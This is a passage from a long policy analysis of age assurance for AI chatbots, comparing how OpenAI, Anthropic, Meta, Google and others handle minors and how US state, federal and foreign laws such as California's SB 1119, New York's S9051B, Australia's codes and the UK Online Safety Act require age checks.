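The 12% figure became news because OpenAI was planning to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, which Altman had announced in October 2025. According to The Decoder, the plan was to start with text and exclude erotic images, voice and video. OpenAI's council of advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed the idea when the company briefed them in January 2026. They argued that erotic chats could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would inevitably get access. One adviser warned of a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

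Errors in age prediction would have mattered more under OpenAI's planned adult mode. A minor whom the system mistakes for an adult today gets the ordinary adult version, but under adult mode the same mistake could also have opened erotic chats, if a prediction alone had been enough to unlock them. If OpenAI had instead required proof of age from every user who wanted the feature, minors' access would have depended on how often Persona's check missed them, and adults who declined the check would have lost access only to erotic chats.

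OpenAI postponed the launch of erotic chats in ChatGPT in early March, saying it wanted to focus on other products. Later that month, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) says the company did so because it wants to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. A better age check would not make that research unnecessary, because adults can become attached to a chatbot too.

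### Services that turn minors away

Claude has no teen version, so if Anthropic disables the account of a suspected minor, that person must pass Yoti's age check to regain access. They can use a selfie, a photograph of an ID or an "over 18" credential from Yoti's app. On its help page, the company does not specify which "indicators of minor activity" it looks for or how often they are wrong. Anthropic is also introducing a separate block in its mobile app, based on the app store's age signal, in stages across US states.

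With the same error rates, adults would make up a larger share of the accounts flagged by an adults-only service, because fewer minors get past its sign-up question. Suppose that one Claude user in a hundred is a minor and that Anthropic's system has the same error rates as in the ChatGPT example. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 88 of the 100 minors and 495 of the 9,900 adults, so about 85% of the disabled accounts would belong to adults. To lower that share to about 10% while catching just as many minors, it could flag no more than about one adult in a thousand. Unless Anthropic has better evidence than OpenAI, it can keep that share low only by missing more minors.

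Character.AI is a service whose main function is chatting with invented characters. In November 2025 it closed open-ended chat to users under 18 but let them keep using other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready, while letting them keep using Meta AI, its general assistant. The rule covered people who had given a teenager's birth date and people Meta suspected of being teenagers based on its age prediction. An adult misclassified as a teenager would therefore lose the characters but keep the assistant.

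### Gemini and Grok

Google admits younger children than OpenAI does. Children under 13 use Gemini through an account that a parent supervises with Google's Family Link, so Google gets their age from a parent instead of predicting it. A parent is a better source, but that does not make the product safer by itself. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both the under-13 and teen versions "High Risk" and concluded that each looked like the adult Gemini with some safety features added. ChatGPT for Teens also fits that description, going by Constantin's account of how OpenAI built it.

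Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, seemed to do the least to separate minors from adults. Common Sense Media (2026) judged in January that it did not adequately identify users under 18 and that its safety guardrails were weak. Grok also generates images and video and offers AI companions. Minors it fails to identify can therefore use the kind of companion that Character.AI and Meta were withdrawing from teenagers at about the same time.

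### Excluding minors, restricting them, or unlocking more for adults

These designs give teenagers different reasons to be honest about their age. A 16-year-old who tells Anthropic the truth can't get an account, so every minor who wants to use Claude has to lie, and Anthropic has to detect people who are already hiding their age. An honest 16-year-old can still use ChatGPT for help with algebra, and doesn't have to open a new account or change anything, as Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, points out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Teenagers have less reason to be honest as the teen version becomes more annoying, though, and a parent's Study Hours may be enough to make some of them open a second account with an earlier birth year.

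Common Sense Media's institute has changed its position on whether chatbot companies should offer minors a separate version or keep them off. In August, Torney and Radesky wrote that distinct, age-appropriate versions for minors were the right direction. After its tests, the institute called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent testing shows that the protections work, which Fowler described as making ChatGPT 18+. Much of the institute's case is based on how the teen version behaves once it is on.

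An 18+ rule would do little to fix errors about age. In the institute's own test, a user who gave an adult birth date but claimed to be 13 stayed in the adult version for at least a week. The rule would give all the teenagers who now state their real age the same incentive to lie.

The rule would work better alongside another recommendation in Constantin's assessment, that OpenAI treat all users as minors until it has verified that they are adults. Combined with a teen version in place of a ban, this is the unlocking design, in which everyone starts with restrictions and adults prove their age to remove them. Teenagers then gain nothing by lying about their birth date, and those whom age prediction would have missed are restricted too. The burden falls on adults instead: if 90% of 700 million adults were willing and able to prove their age, 630 million people would have to show a face or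 a document. The other 70 million would stay in the restricted version, twice as many as in the 5% example. A company can reduce this burden by requiring proof only for the functions that could harm minors most, such as erotic chat, and using age prediction for everything else.

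## What does US law require of chatbot operators about age?

From 1 January 2027, New York will bar chatbot operators from offering certain features to any user in the state until they have checked that the user is an adult, which comes close to making the unlocking design compulsory. A California law that starts the same day lets operators choose between checking ages and giving every user a minor's protections. An older California law adds requirements only once the operator knows that a user is a minor. Congress has debated age checks for chatbots but has not required them, so the requirements come from state laws. By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

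| Law | What triggers the duties | Chatbots covered | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Knowing that a user is a minor | Companion chatbots | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Offering a companion chatbot at all | Companion chatbots, same definition | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one | Age duty 1 January 2027, most others 1 July 2027 |
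| New York S9051B | Offering any of 12 listed features | Nearly all chatbots that can talk about open-ended topics | Up to $25,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |

### When the operator knows

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, on 13 October 2025. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give adaptive, human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots that were not designed for companionship.

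Three duties in California's SB 243 apply only to users the operator knows to be minors. The operator must tell the minor that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and sexual encouragement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a briefing for legislators on the later bill, lists these duties.

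According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, most companion chatbot laws protect minors only where the operator knows, or has reason to believe, that a user is a minor. This gives operators an incentive not to find out. An operator that accepts typed birth dates knows only about minors who enter their real ones, and can lawfully give the adult version to a 14-year-old who enters an adult's birth date.

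A stricter 2025 bill, AB 1064, would have barred offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual interactions. Newsom vetoed it and promised to work on a replacement. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then jointly proposed a ballot measure, but dropped it after child safety groups objected to its content and the process. SB 1119 builds on the proposed measure.

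### Check ages, or protect everyone

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Under the text on CalMatters' legislative tracker (2026), an operator can comply either by determining each user's age or by applying the protections for children to all its users.

An operator that chooses to determine ages must use the age signal from the user's phone or computer if there is one. If the signal isn't enough to determine the user's age, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires it to have reasonably determined that the user is not a minor. Eichen and Leong expect this standard to matter most for people who use a chatbot in a web browser. The state's attorney general proposed rules for the standard in May 2026 and was due to finish them by the end of the year. The proposed rules would allow facial analysis,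 government ID and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but not self-declaration.

An operator that treats every user as a child instead of checking ages would restrict adults too. Children's accounts start with the chatbot's memory of past conversations off, no push notifications, and limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a linked parent can change those settings. The operator must leave them in place until it has "actual knowledge" that the user is an adult, so someone who uses a chatbot for five hours of work a day would still have to prove their age to get past the daily limit.

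The rest of the law applies only to operators that admit children. They must assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, maintain a crisis protocol, publish a child safety policy and, if their revenue is at least $500 million a year, pay for independent audits from 2029. They must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including simulated romance, claims to be conscious and flattery that is excessive for the context. An operator that excludes minors only has to check ages and publish an outline of how it does so. SB 1119 therefore makes Anthropic's approach of excluding minors much cheaper than OpenAI's approach of admitting them. Rewarding operators for excluding teenagers is odd if teenagers benefit from a restricted chatbot, and the state offers nothing to offset this incentive.

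The age duty has no delayed start, so it takes effect with the law on 1 January 2027, but the protections for children don't start until 1 July. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors, and nothing in the text postpones the deletion. On a plain reading, operators in California will have to sort minors from adults for six months while few state duties depend on the result. It is also unclear what an operator that chose to protect everyone would have to do in those months, since the protections it must extend will not yet be in force.

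Public prosecutors enforce the age duty. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over several of the protections, such as the crisis protocol or the time limits, but not over the age check. Because the penalties prosecutors can seek depend on the number of affected children, an operator can be penalized under this law for classifying a child as an adult, but not for classifying an adult as a child.

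### How California's age signal works

SB 1119's preferred evidence of age comes from the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which Newsom signed in October 2025. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) lists AB 1043 and the 2024 social media law among three California age laws due to start on 1 January 2027. Both standards that operators must use to determine ages will therefore be new when the duty begins.

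Under the Act, the age signal is based on a birth date or age that someone enters when setting up the device (CalMatters, 2026). Apps receive one of four age brackets (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over) and no name. *AB 1856* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes parents setting up the device for a child who is its main user. A chatbot's developer must request the bracket when someone downloads and launches the app. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, so developers no longer benefit from not finding out, at least for apps.

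Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* presents the phone's age signal as an alternative to checks by each site, which carry a risk of data breaches, and notes that large technology companies supported it. But the signal still relies on users declaring their own age, and California treats such declarations inconsistently. A 15-year-old's false birth date counts if the phone passes it to the app, but the proposed rules would not let the operator accept the same date typed into a browser.

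The Act told developers to prefer their own information over the age reported by the phone when that information was clear and convincing evidence of a different age. Whether a prediction from someone's chat topics meets that standard is uncertain. If it does, OpenAI would have to act on its age prediction even when an iPhone reports an adult. If it doesn't, OpenAI could treat the age the phone reports as final, even for a teenager who had entered a false birth date and spent months chatting about homework.

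### New York's rule: check first

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. The final version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lets operators provide "unsafe AI companion features" only if they do not know that the user is a minor and have used an approved method to determine that the user is not one. The second condition makes the law work differently from SB 243, because adults also go without the listed features until they have been through a check.

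The word "companion" is misleading because the law covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It exempts customer service bots and research, efficiency and technical tools, provided they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems a business uses internally.

The 12 features include some that few people would defend, such as promoting suicide, encouraging secrecy or generating sexually explicit material. Others are ordinary parts of a conversation, such as expressing personal opinions, implying a professional relationship with the user, or flattering the user in any way. The list also covers using personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. An adult in New York who refuses an age check should therefore expect the chatbot to stop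 using, for example, what they said last week about having diabetes.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as introduced in January, treated a chatbot's use of "I", "my" and "me" as an unsafe feature and let injured people sue. Legislators removed both provisions but widened the rule on flattery, which had applied only where a chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety. In May, The Business Council, a business lobby, argued in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) that an earlier draft would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools. The final law does not ban minors, but an operator that cannot reliably stop its model from offering opinions or praise may decide that excluding them is safer. New York parents can let a child have a personalised social media feed, but the chatbot law has no exception for parental consent.

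The final version of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and both LaCasse and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, give that date. Some reports give later dates, probably because the January version would have taken effect 180 days after becoming law, on 26 April 2027. The final version applies, so operators had about nine weeks to prepare.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Besides fines and damages, she can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a company whose main asset is a trained model, such an order could matter far more than $25,000.

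### Which checks New York accepts

New York's chatbot law uses the age-check methods in the state's rules on social media feeds. Those rules, made under the SAFE for Kids Act, take effect on 25 January 2027, so an interim standard in the chatbot law applies from 1 to 24 January. Methods must reasonably guard against circumvention. Operators must offer more than one, including at least one that either doesn't require government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators can accept a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.

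LaCasse's statement that operators will have to use multiple methods of checking age is true of the interim standard, but that requirement lapses once the social media rules are in force, unless the attorney general writes a new one for chatbots. Winecoff points out in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice, What Can Policymakers Learn* (2026) that the social media rules do not generally require a choice of methods, although an operator that accepts government ID must usually offer an alternative. Whichever rules apply, operators must delete age data immediately after a check unless another law requires them to keep it.

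ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains that the rules allow age estimation, age inference and age verification, so a system like OpenAI's age prediction could qualify. It would have to pass annual tests by an accredited outside body. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the maximum false acceptance rate for each age and adds that a method must detect at least 98% of circumvention attempts.

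The next table compares the limits for teenagers with the bell-curve estimator from the earlier example, whose estimates have a standard deviation of three years.

| True age | New York's limit | Passes with a threshold of 18 | Passes with a threshold of 21.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 2% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 2% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 16 | 8% | 25% | 4% |
| 17 | 15% | 37% | 8% |

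With a threshold of 18, the estimator exceeds the limits at every age. A threshold of 21.2 just meets them all. The limit for 15-year-olds is the hardest to meet because it is much lower than the limit for 16-year-olds. At 21.2, a service could admit about 47% of 21-year-olds on a selfie alone, compared with 9% at the usual challenge age of 25. Real software makes large overestimates more often, so it would need a somewhat higher threshold. Even at 25, Neurotechnology's algorithm, one of the five compared earlier, would exceed the limit for 17-year-olds on NIST's photographs. If ChatGPT's reported 12% miss rate were the same at every age, it would be acceptable only for 17-year-olds.

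The error-rate limits exclude inconclusive results, which creates a possible loophole. Winecoff notes that an operator can presume a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other knowledge that they are a minor. A method that often gave inconclusive results for teenagers could therefore have a low error rate and still admit many of them. The tests do cover inconclusive results, which should deter the worst designs. The chatbot law borrows the permissible "methods", but it is unclear whether it also adopts the presumption and the appeals process in the social media rules.

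Winecoff's main complaint is that the rules set no limit on false rejections. Testers must measure how often a method mistakes adults for minors, but a poor result doesn't disqualify it. She argues that this pushes companies towards methods that wrongly refuse adults. The pressure is stronger for chatbots, because an operator can withhold the listed features from every adult in New York without breaking any rule.

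### Colorado

Colorado's HB26-1263, also passed in 2026, is broader than California's law. Eichen and Leong describe it as requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, whether or not it can act as a companion. Based on draft rules the state's attorney general released in August, they expect largely the same techniques to satisfy both states. If so, an operator could build one system for both, but New York's error limits and certification would still require separate proof that the system works.

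### What Congress has considered

The most developed federal proposal on age checks for chatbots is the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Josh Hawley in October of that year. It would ban minors from AI companions and make operators verify that all other users are adults. The Senate Judiciary Committee sent an amended version, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. The two versions differ most in which users would have to prove their age.

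| | As introduced | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Users who need an account and an age check | Everyone who uses an AI chatbot | Everyone who uses an AI companion |
| AI companion | A chatbot designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship and either shows attachment, responds to emotional disclosures or keeps up a persona |
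| Accepted evidence | Government ID or another reliable, commercially reasonable method | The same, plus bank, operating system or app store records based on verified ID |
| Number of checks | Every user must go through every method the operator uses | One or more methods that give reasonable certainty |
| Reminder that the chatbot is an AI | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
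| Maximum penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Both versions of the bill would freeze existing accounts on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, and reopen each one only after an age check. Under the introduced text, this would apply to every chatbot account in the United States. The amended text covers only companion chatbots, but its definition could still include a general assistant if someone regularly confides in it and it responds warmly, in which case many ChatGPT accounts would freeze too.

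Neither version would accept a typed birth date alone. The amended text accepts age information from an operating system only if it comes from a verified ID. California's operating-system signal does not have to, so an operator could follow California's rule and still fail the federal one. Both versions limit the collection and retention of age data and forbid operators from sharing it. The amendment extends those duties to outside verification companies and rules out companies closely tied to certain foreign adversaries.

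The House passed the KIDS Act in June 2026, and a Senate committee advanced a separate set of children's online safety bills in August. Another bill, the CHATBOT Act, would rely on parental accounts instead. None had become law by late October, when Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Any bill that has not passed both houses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

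Meanwhile, states can use laws unrelated to age checks. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### The constitutional objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and it protects reading and listening as well as speaking. The main objection to age checks is their effect on adults. A service can't identify minors without checking everyone, so adults have to provide an image of their face, a document or a record of their habits before they can read or write legal material. Some will refuse, and others will pass the check but avoid sensitive subjects because they no longer feel anonymous. The Supreme Court has long protected anonymous speech. In 1995, for example, it struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

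NetChoice's *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* argues that the rules New York's chatbot law borrows are unconstitutional. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, points out that courts have overturned similar laws in other states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers even California's age signal unconstitutional, although it accepts that the law does not require anyone to verify an age. Its argument there also concerns young people, who could lose access to lawful speech because of their age bracket.

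Whether such challenges succeed depends largely on which level of scrutiny the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts as little speech as possible, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, so laws often survive.

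### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to survive than strict scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the six-justice majority, reasoned that states may keep minors from such material, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that adults have no constitutional right to see the material without giving that proof. He therefore considered the burden on adults incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to protected speech based on its content.

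*Paxton* gives states a strong defence for the part of the chatbot laws that requires operators to check ages before a chatbot produces sexually explicit material, because the Texas law was similar. But its reasoning depended on minors having no right to that material, and the same is not obviously true of a chatbot's opinions, compliments or memory of earlier conversations. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let the state create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for minors. New York's list of 12 features comes much closer to creating such a category than the Texas law did.

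### App stores and bookshops

A Texas law on app stores tested how far *Paxton* reaches. It would have required stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloaded any app. Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, blocked it in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect. He compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission for each book a child wanted to buy. He applied strict scrutiny because the law covered nearly all apps, few of which contain anything a state may keep from minors.

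The ruling was preliminary, so it decided only whether Texas could enforce the law while the case continued. Pitman's bookshop comparison is still a problem for chatbot laws, because a general-purpose chatbot also offers chemistry, poetry and legal information in one place. California's signal is easier to defend than the Texas scheme because it requires no verification and no consent for each download. New York's law is easier to defend in another respect, since a user whose age hasn't been checked keeps the chatbot and loses only the listed features. It is harder to defend where those features are a form of expression.

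### Is a chatbot's output speech?

All of this assumes that a chatbot's replies are speech in the constitutional sense. If they are not, the state has much more freedom to regulate them, as it does with the design of a car. The best-known ruling on this question came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google, which she filed after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to dismiss most of the case and was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

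The ruling was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Conway left the question open and let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final answer.

Users' First Amendment rights may matter more than the company's. Even if a chatbot's output isn't speech in the constitutional sense, what a person types to it is, and a reader's interest in an explanation of abortion law doesn't depend on whether a human wrote it. Requiring adults to pass an age check before using a chatbot burdens both their speech and their reading. This is a good reason to doubt that states can win simply by arguing that a chatbot's output isn't speech.

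### How the states can reply

The design of the statutes is part of the states' answer. Age brackets and pass-or-fail selfie checks do not tell the operator who an adult is, and New York requires operators to delete age data immediately. California can add that its law does not require age checks, since operators may apply the protections to every user instead. But an adult who refuses a check may then be limited to two hours a day, which weakens that argument.

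States can also argue that they are regulating products rather than ideas. New York's law describes its targets as design features, and several of them involve deception, such as a chatbot claiming to be human. The argument is persuasive for those features because states have broad power to stop businesses from deceiving customers. It is weaker for any feature that amounts to expressing an opinion, because courts usually look at what a law restricts rather than how the law labels it.

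If a court applies strict scrutiny, the state must prove that the harm is serious and that no less restrictive measure would work. The GUARD Act's findings already use the language of that test, describing the protection of children from chatbots that simulate human interaction as a compelling governmental interest. The suicides that prompted these laws make that interest hard to deny. Ruling out less restrictive measures is more difficult, because an operator could offer parental controls or apply self-harm protections to everyone without asking anyone's age. A state would need evidence that such measures protect fewer children than an age check does.

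### What remains undecided

Vagueness is a separate problem for New York. A court can strike down a law if people of ordinary intelligence can't tell what it forbids. LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, who finds it "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general could issue regulations that settle questions like whether "good question" counts as flattery. Until she does, cautious operators will probably restrict their chatbots more than legislators intended.

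The Supreme Court has not decided which test applies to an age check on a service that offers mostly lawful speech to people of all ages. A chatbot case would raise both that question and the one Judge Conway left open. A court could also uphold the age check for the sexual material on New York's list and strike it down for opinions. The statute's severability clause lets the remaining parts stand if a court strikes one down.

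California's age requirement is harder to challenge in full before the attorney general finishes the rules behind it, because a court cannot easily measure the burden on browser users without knowing whether they will need a selfie, a document or a cryptographic proof. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, treated a challenge to the 2024 social media law's age provisions as premature for this reason in 2025.

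Federal law could also displace these statutes, but Congress has not passed a law that does so. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, as Levy notes, but his warning does not repeal their laws. The GUARD Act would leave in force any state law that protects users at least as well as it does. If it passed, operators would have to meet the federal standard for companions and New York's standard for everything else.

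## What do other governments require?

Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China all have rules that affect age checks on chatbots, but none uses a list of conversational features as New York does. Australia's rules depend on what material a chatbot can produce, and the UK's depend on what kind of service it is. EU law mainly limits what evidence an operator may collect, and does less to require any. China bars minors from one type of product, and most accounts there can already be traced to a named person.

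| | Chatbots covered | When the operator must check age | Standard for the check | Can an adult stay anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Those that can generate pornography, self-harm material or certain violent material | Before giving access, if the risk to children is high | Accurate, robust, fair and reliable | Yes, if the operator chooses a suitable method |
| United Kingdom | Those that search several websites, let users share content or can generate pornography | Before showing pornography, and elsewhere where proportionate | "Highly effective" for pornography | Yes, if the operator chooses a suitable method |
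| European Union | Online platforms; data protection law covers every chatbot | No general duty | Five tests, without numerical limits | The law favours it |
| China | Those that simulate a person in continuing emotional interaction | Minors may not have virtual partners, so the operator must know who they are | Builds on real-name registration | Sometimes from other users, but not from the state |

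### Australia: what the chatbot can produce

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes are legally enforceable. Industry bodies drafted them, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered them. The code most relevant to chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*.

That code, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), covers services on which people can use AI to generate pornography, self-harm material or certain violent material, and a note in it gives companion chatbots as an example. The operator must rate the risk that Australian children will generate each kind of material. If the risk is high, it must check users' ages before they can enter the service or generate the material, where technically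 feasible and reasonably practicable. If the risk is moderate, it may instead stop the model from producing the material for anyone and regularly test the block. These duties do not apply to a chatbot whose controls make the risk "immaterial".

California also lets operators protect everyone instead of checking ages, but Australia's version restricts adults much less. Australian adults lose access to explicit and violent material, while Californians who decline a check may also face a two-hour daily limit. OpenAI would probably have needed to check ages in Australia to offer the erotic chats it shelved, because the alternative is to block erotica for everyone.

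Operators choose how to check age, and the codes do not require government ID or any sharing of user data with the government, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026). A companion service can check age at log-in or only when someone asks for restricted material, so some adults may never have to prove their age, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

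The code contains little about relationships with chatbots. A chatbot that plays a 13-year-old's devoted boyfriend, without producing explicit material or encouraging self-harm, could fall outside the age-check duty. The duty also does not apply to websites where people share AI models, even if visitors can run a model there to generate restricted material, because the code puts those sites in a separate category.

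### What the Australian codes have changed so far

In October 2025, before the code took effect, eSafety sent legal notices to four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children. It reported in March 2026 that all four had relied mainly on users stating their own age. It also estimated, from a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, that about 200,000 Australian children had used an AI companion.

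In response, Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australians, Chub AI withdrew from the country, and Nomi promised further age checks. Chai replaced free chats with a paid subscription, which eSafety counted as an improvement, although a subscription shows only that somebody can pay. None of these changes followed a penalty, so the notices and the approaching start date seem to have been enough to make most of the companies act.

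Formal enforcement has concentrated on services other than companion chatbots. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists three actions taken under the codes by 6 November 2026. It does not name the providers or identify any of the services as a companion chatbot. The first two actions, in May and June, were over missing age checks on services that generate restricted material. The third, in November, was against a provider that had not assessed its risks or answered eSafety's questions about them.

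eSafety (2026) described the target of its first action as a "nudify" service, which turns photographs of real people into sexual images. Its Argentina-based provider, with nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month, had ignored the regulator's earlier approaches. eSafety gave it 14 days to comply. The maximum penalty of A$49.5 million applies to breaching such a direction, so a company that fails to check ages gets a formal warning before it risks the fine. If a foreign company ignores the direction too, eSafety can order search engines to remove links to its site.

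On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, a broader law that will sit above the codes. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the Act covers AI chatbots and allows fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. The lower house extended the bill's definition of harm to chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that this amendment did not ban children from using chatbots. The amendment addresses the devoted-boyfriend case, which the code's age-check duty can miss. The opposition has promised to repeal the Act if it wins the 2028 election.

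Australia's better-known age rule, which bars under-16s from holding social media accounts, is a separate law.

### United Kingdom: what kind of service it is

The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) is aimed mainly at social media, search engines and pornography sites, and it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot works like one of them. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

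These conditions can treat similar companion apps differently because of web search, which has little to do with why people worry about companions. Suppose two apps have the same character and the same effect on a lonely 14-year-old, but only one can look things up on the web. The Act covers that one as a search service, but not the other. If children are likely to use the covered app, its operator must assess the risks to them and take proportionate measures, which may include age assurance.

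The Act is strictest about pornography, for which a provider must use "highly effective" age assurance. To qualify under Ofcom's guidance, a method must be technically accurate in testing, robust in actual use, reliable (giving reproducible results from trustworthy evidence) and fair to different groups of people. Ofcom sets no maximum error rate, so a company can argue that its system is good enough. New York would instead compare the system with a table of limits.

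Ofcom has already applied the rule to a companion service. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi, whose chatbot characters had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. Ofcom was examining whether Novi had used highly effective checks to keep children from pornography and, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, whether it had assessed if children were likely to use the service. Ofcom could act because pornography was involved. It would have had no case if the characters had offered only affection, without web search or any way for users to share content.

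To close part of this gap, the government announced in February 2026 that it would fast-track changes to online safety law because of AI. It promised to make every chatbot provider follow the Act's duties on illegal content, and to consult on restricting children's use of chatbots. The duties on illegal content would not in themselves require age checks, because that content is illegal for adults too and an operator can comply by blocking it for everyone.

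British ministers plan to go further on social media, barring under-16s from using it from spring 2027. Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026) reported in September that the necessary amendments were due before Parliament in December. Ofcom published recommendations on 29 October for establishing that a user is 16 or over, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. This is harder than establishing that a user is an adult, as Ofcom accepts. If ministers later set an age limit of 16 for companion chatbots, operators would face the same problem.

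### European Union: five tests and a limit on evidence

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms open to minors to protect those users' privacy, safety and security. It defines online platforms as services that spread users' content to the public, so a private conversation with a chatbot does not obviously qualify. Character.AI's public feed of characters fits the definition better than Claude does. Very large search engines have further duties to reduce risks to minors. The threshold for that category is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million.

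The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend age assurance for high-risk services such as pornography and gambling. As Lueks and colleagues summarise them, they judge a method by five tests:

- Accuracy is how precisely the method places users above or below an age limit.
- Reliability is whether it works consistently in real conditions and draws on trustworthy data.
- Robustness is how well it resists circumvention, given what minors of the relevant age can do.
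- Non-intrusiveness is how little it interferes with privacy and other rights.
- Non-discrimination is whether it works for people regardless of factors such as disability, language or ethnic origin.

The Commission and Ofcom use some of the same words with different meanings. Ofcom uses "robust" to describe how a method performs outside the laboratory, which is closer to what the Commission calls reliability. A vendor that claims its product is "robust" therefore needs to specify the jurisdiction.

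The EU differs most from the other systems in its test of non-intrusiveness, which requires a provider to choose the less intrusive of two methods that work about equally well. A service that wants passports has to explain why a selfie check on the phone would not be enough. The EU's tests can also conflict. A document check with a live selfie should be harder to fool than a typed birth date, but it collects far more data and excludes adults without identity documents. The guidelines give no formula for weighing the tests against each other.

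Under Article 28(3) of the DSA, platforms do not have to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. The EU therefore encourages age checks without generally requiring them. Age inference fits this provision because it uses data the company already has. It fits less well with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts how companies reuse data for new purposes. For example, someone who told a chatbot about a divorce to get advice did not share that information so the company could estimate their age.

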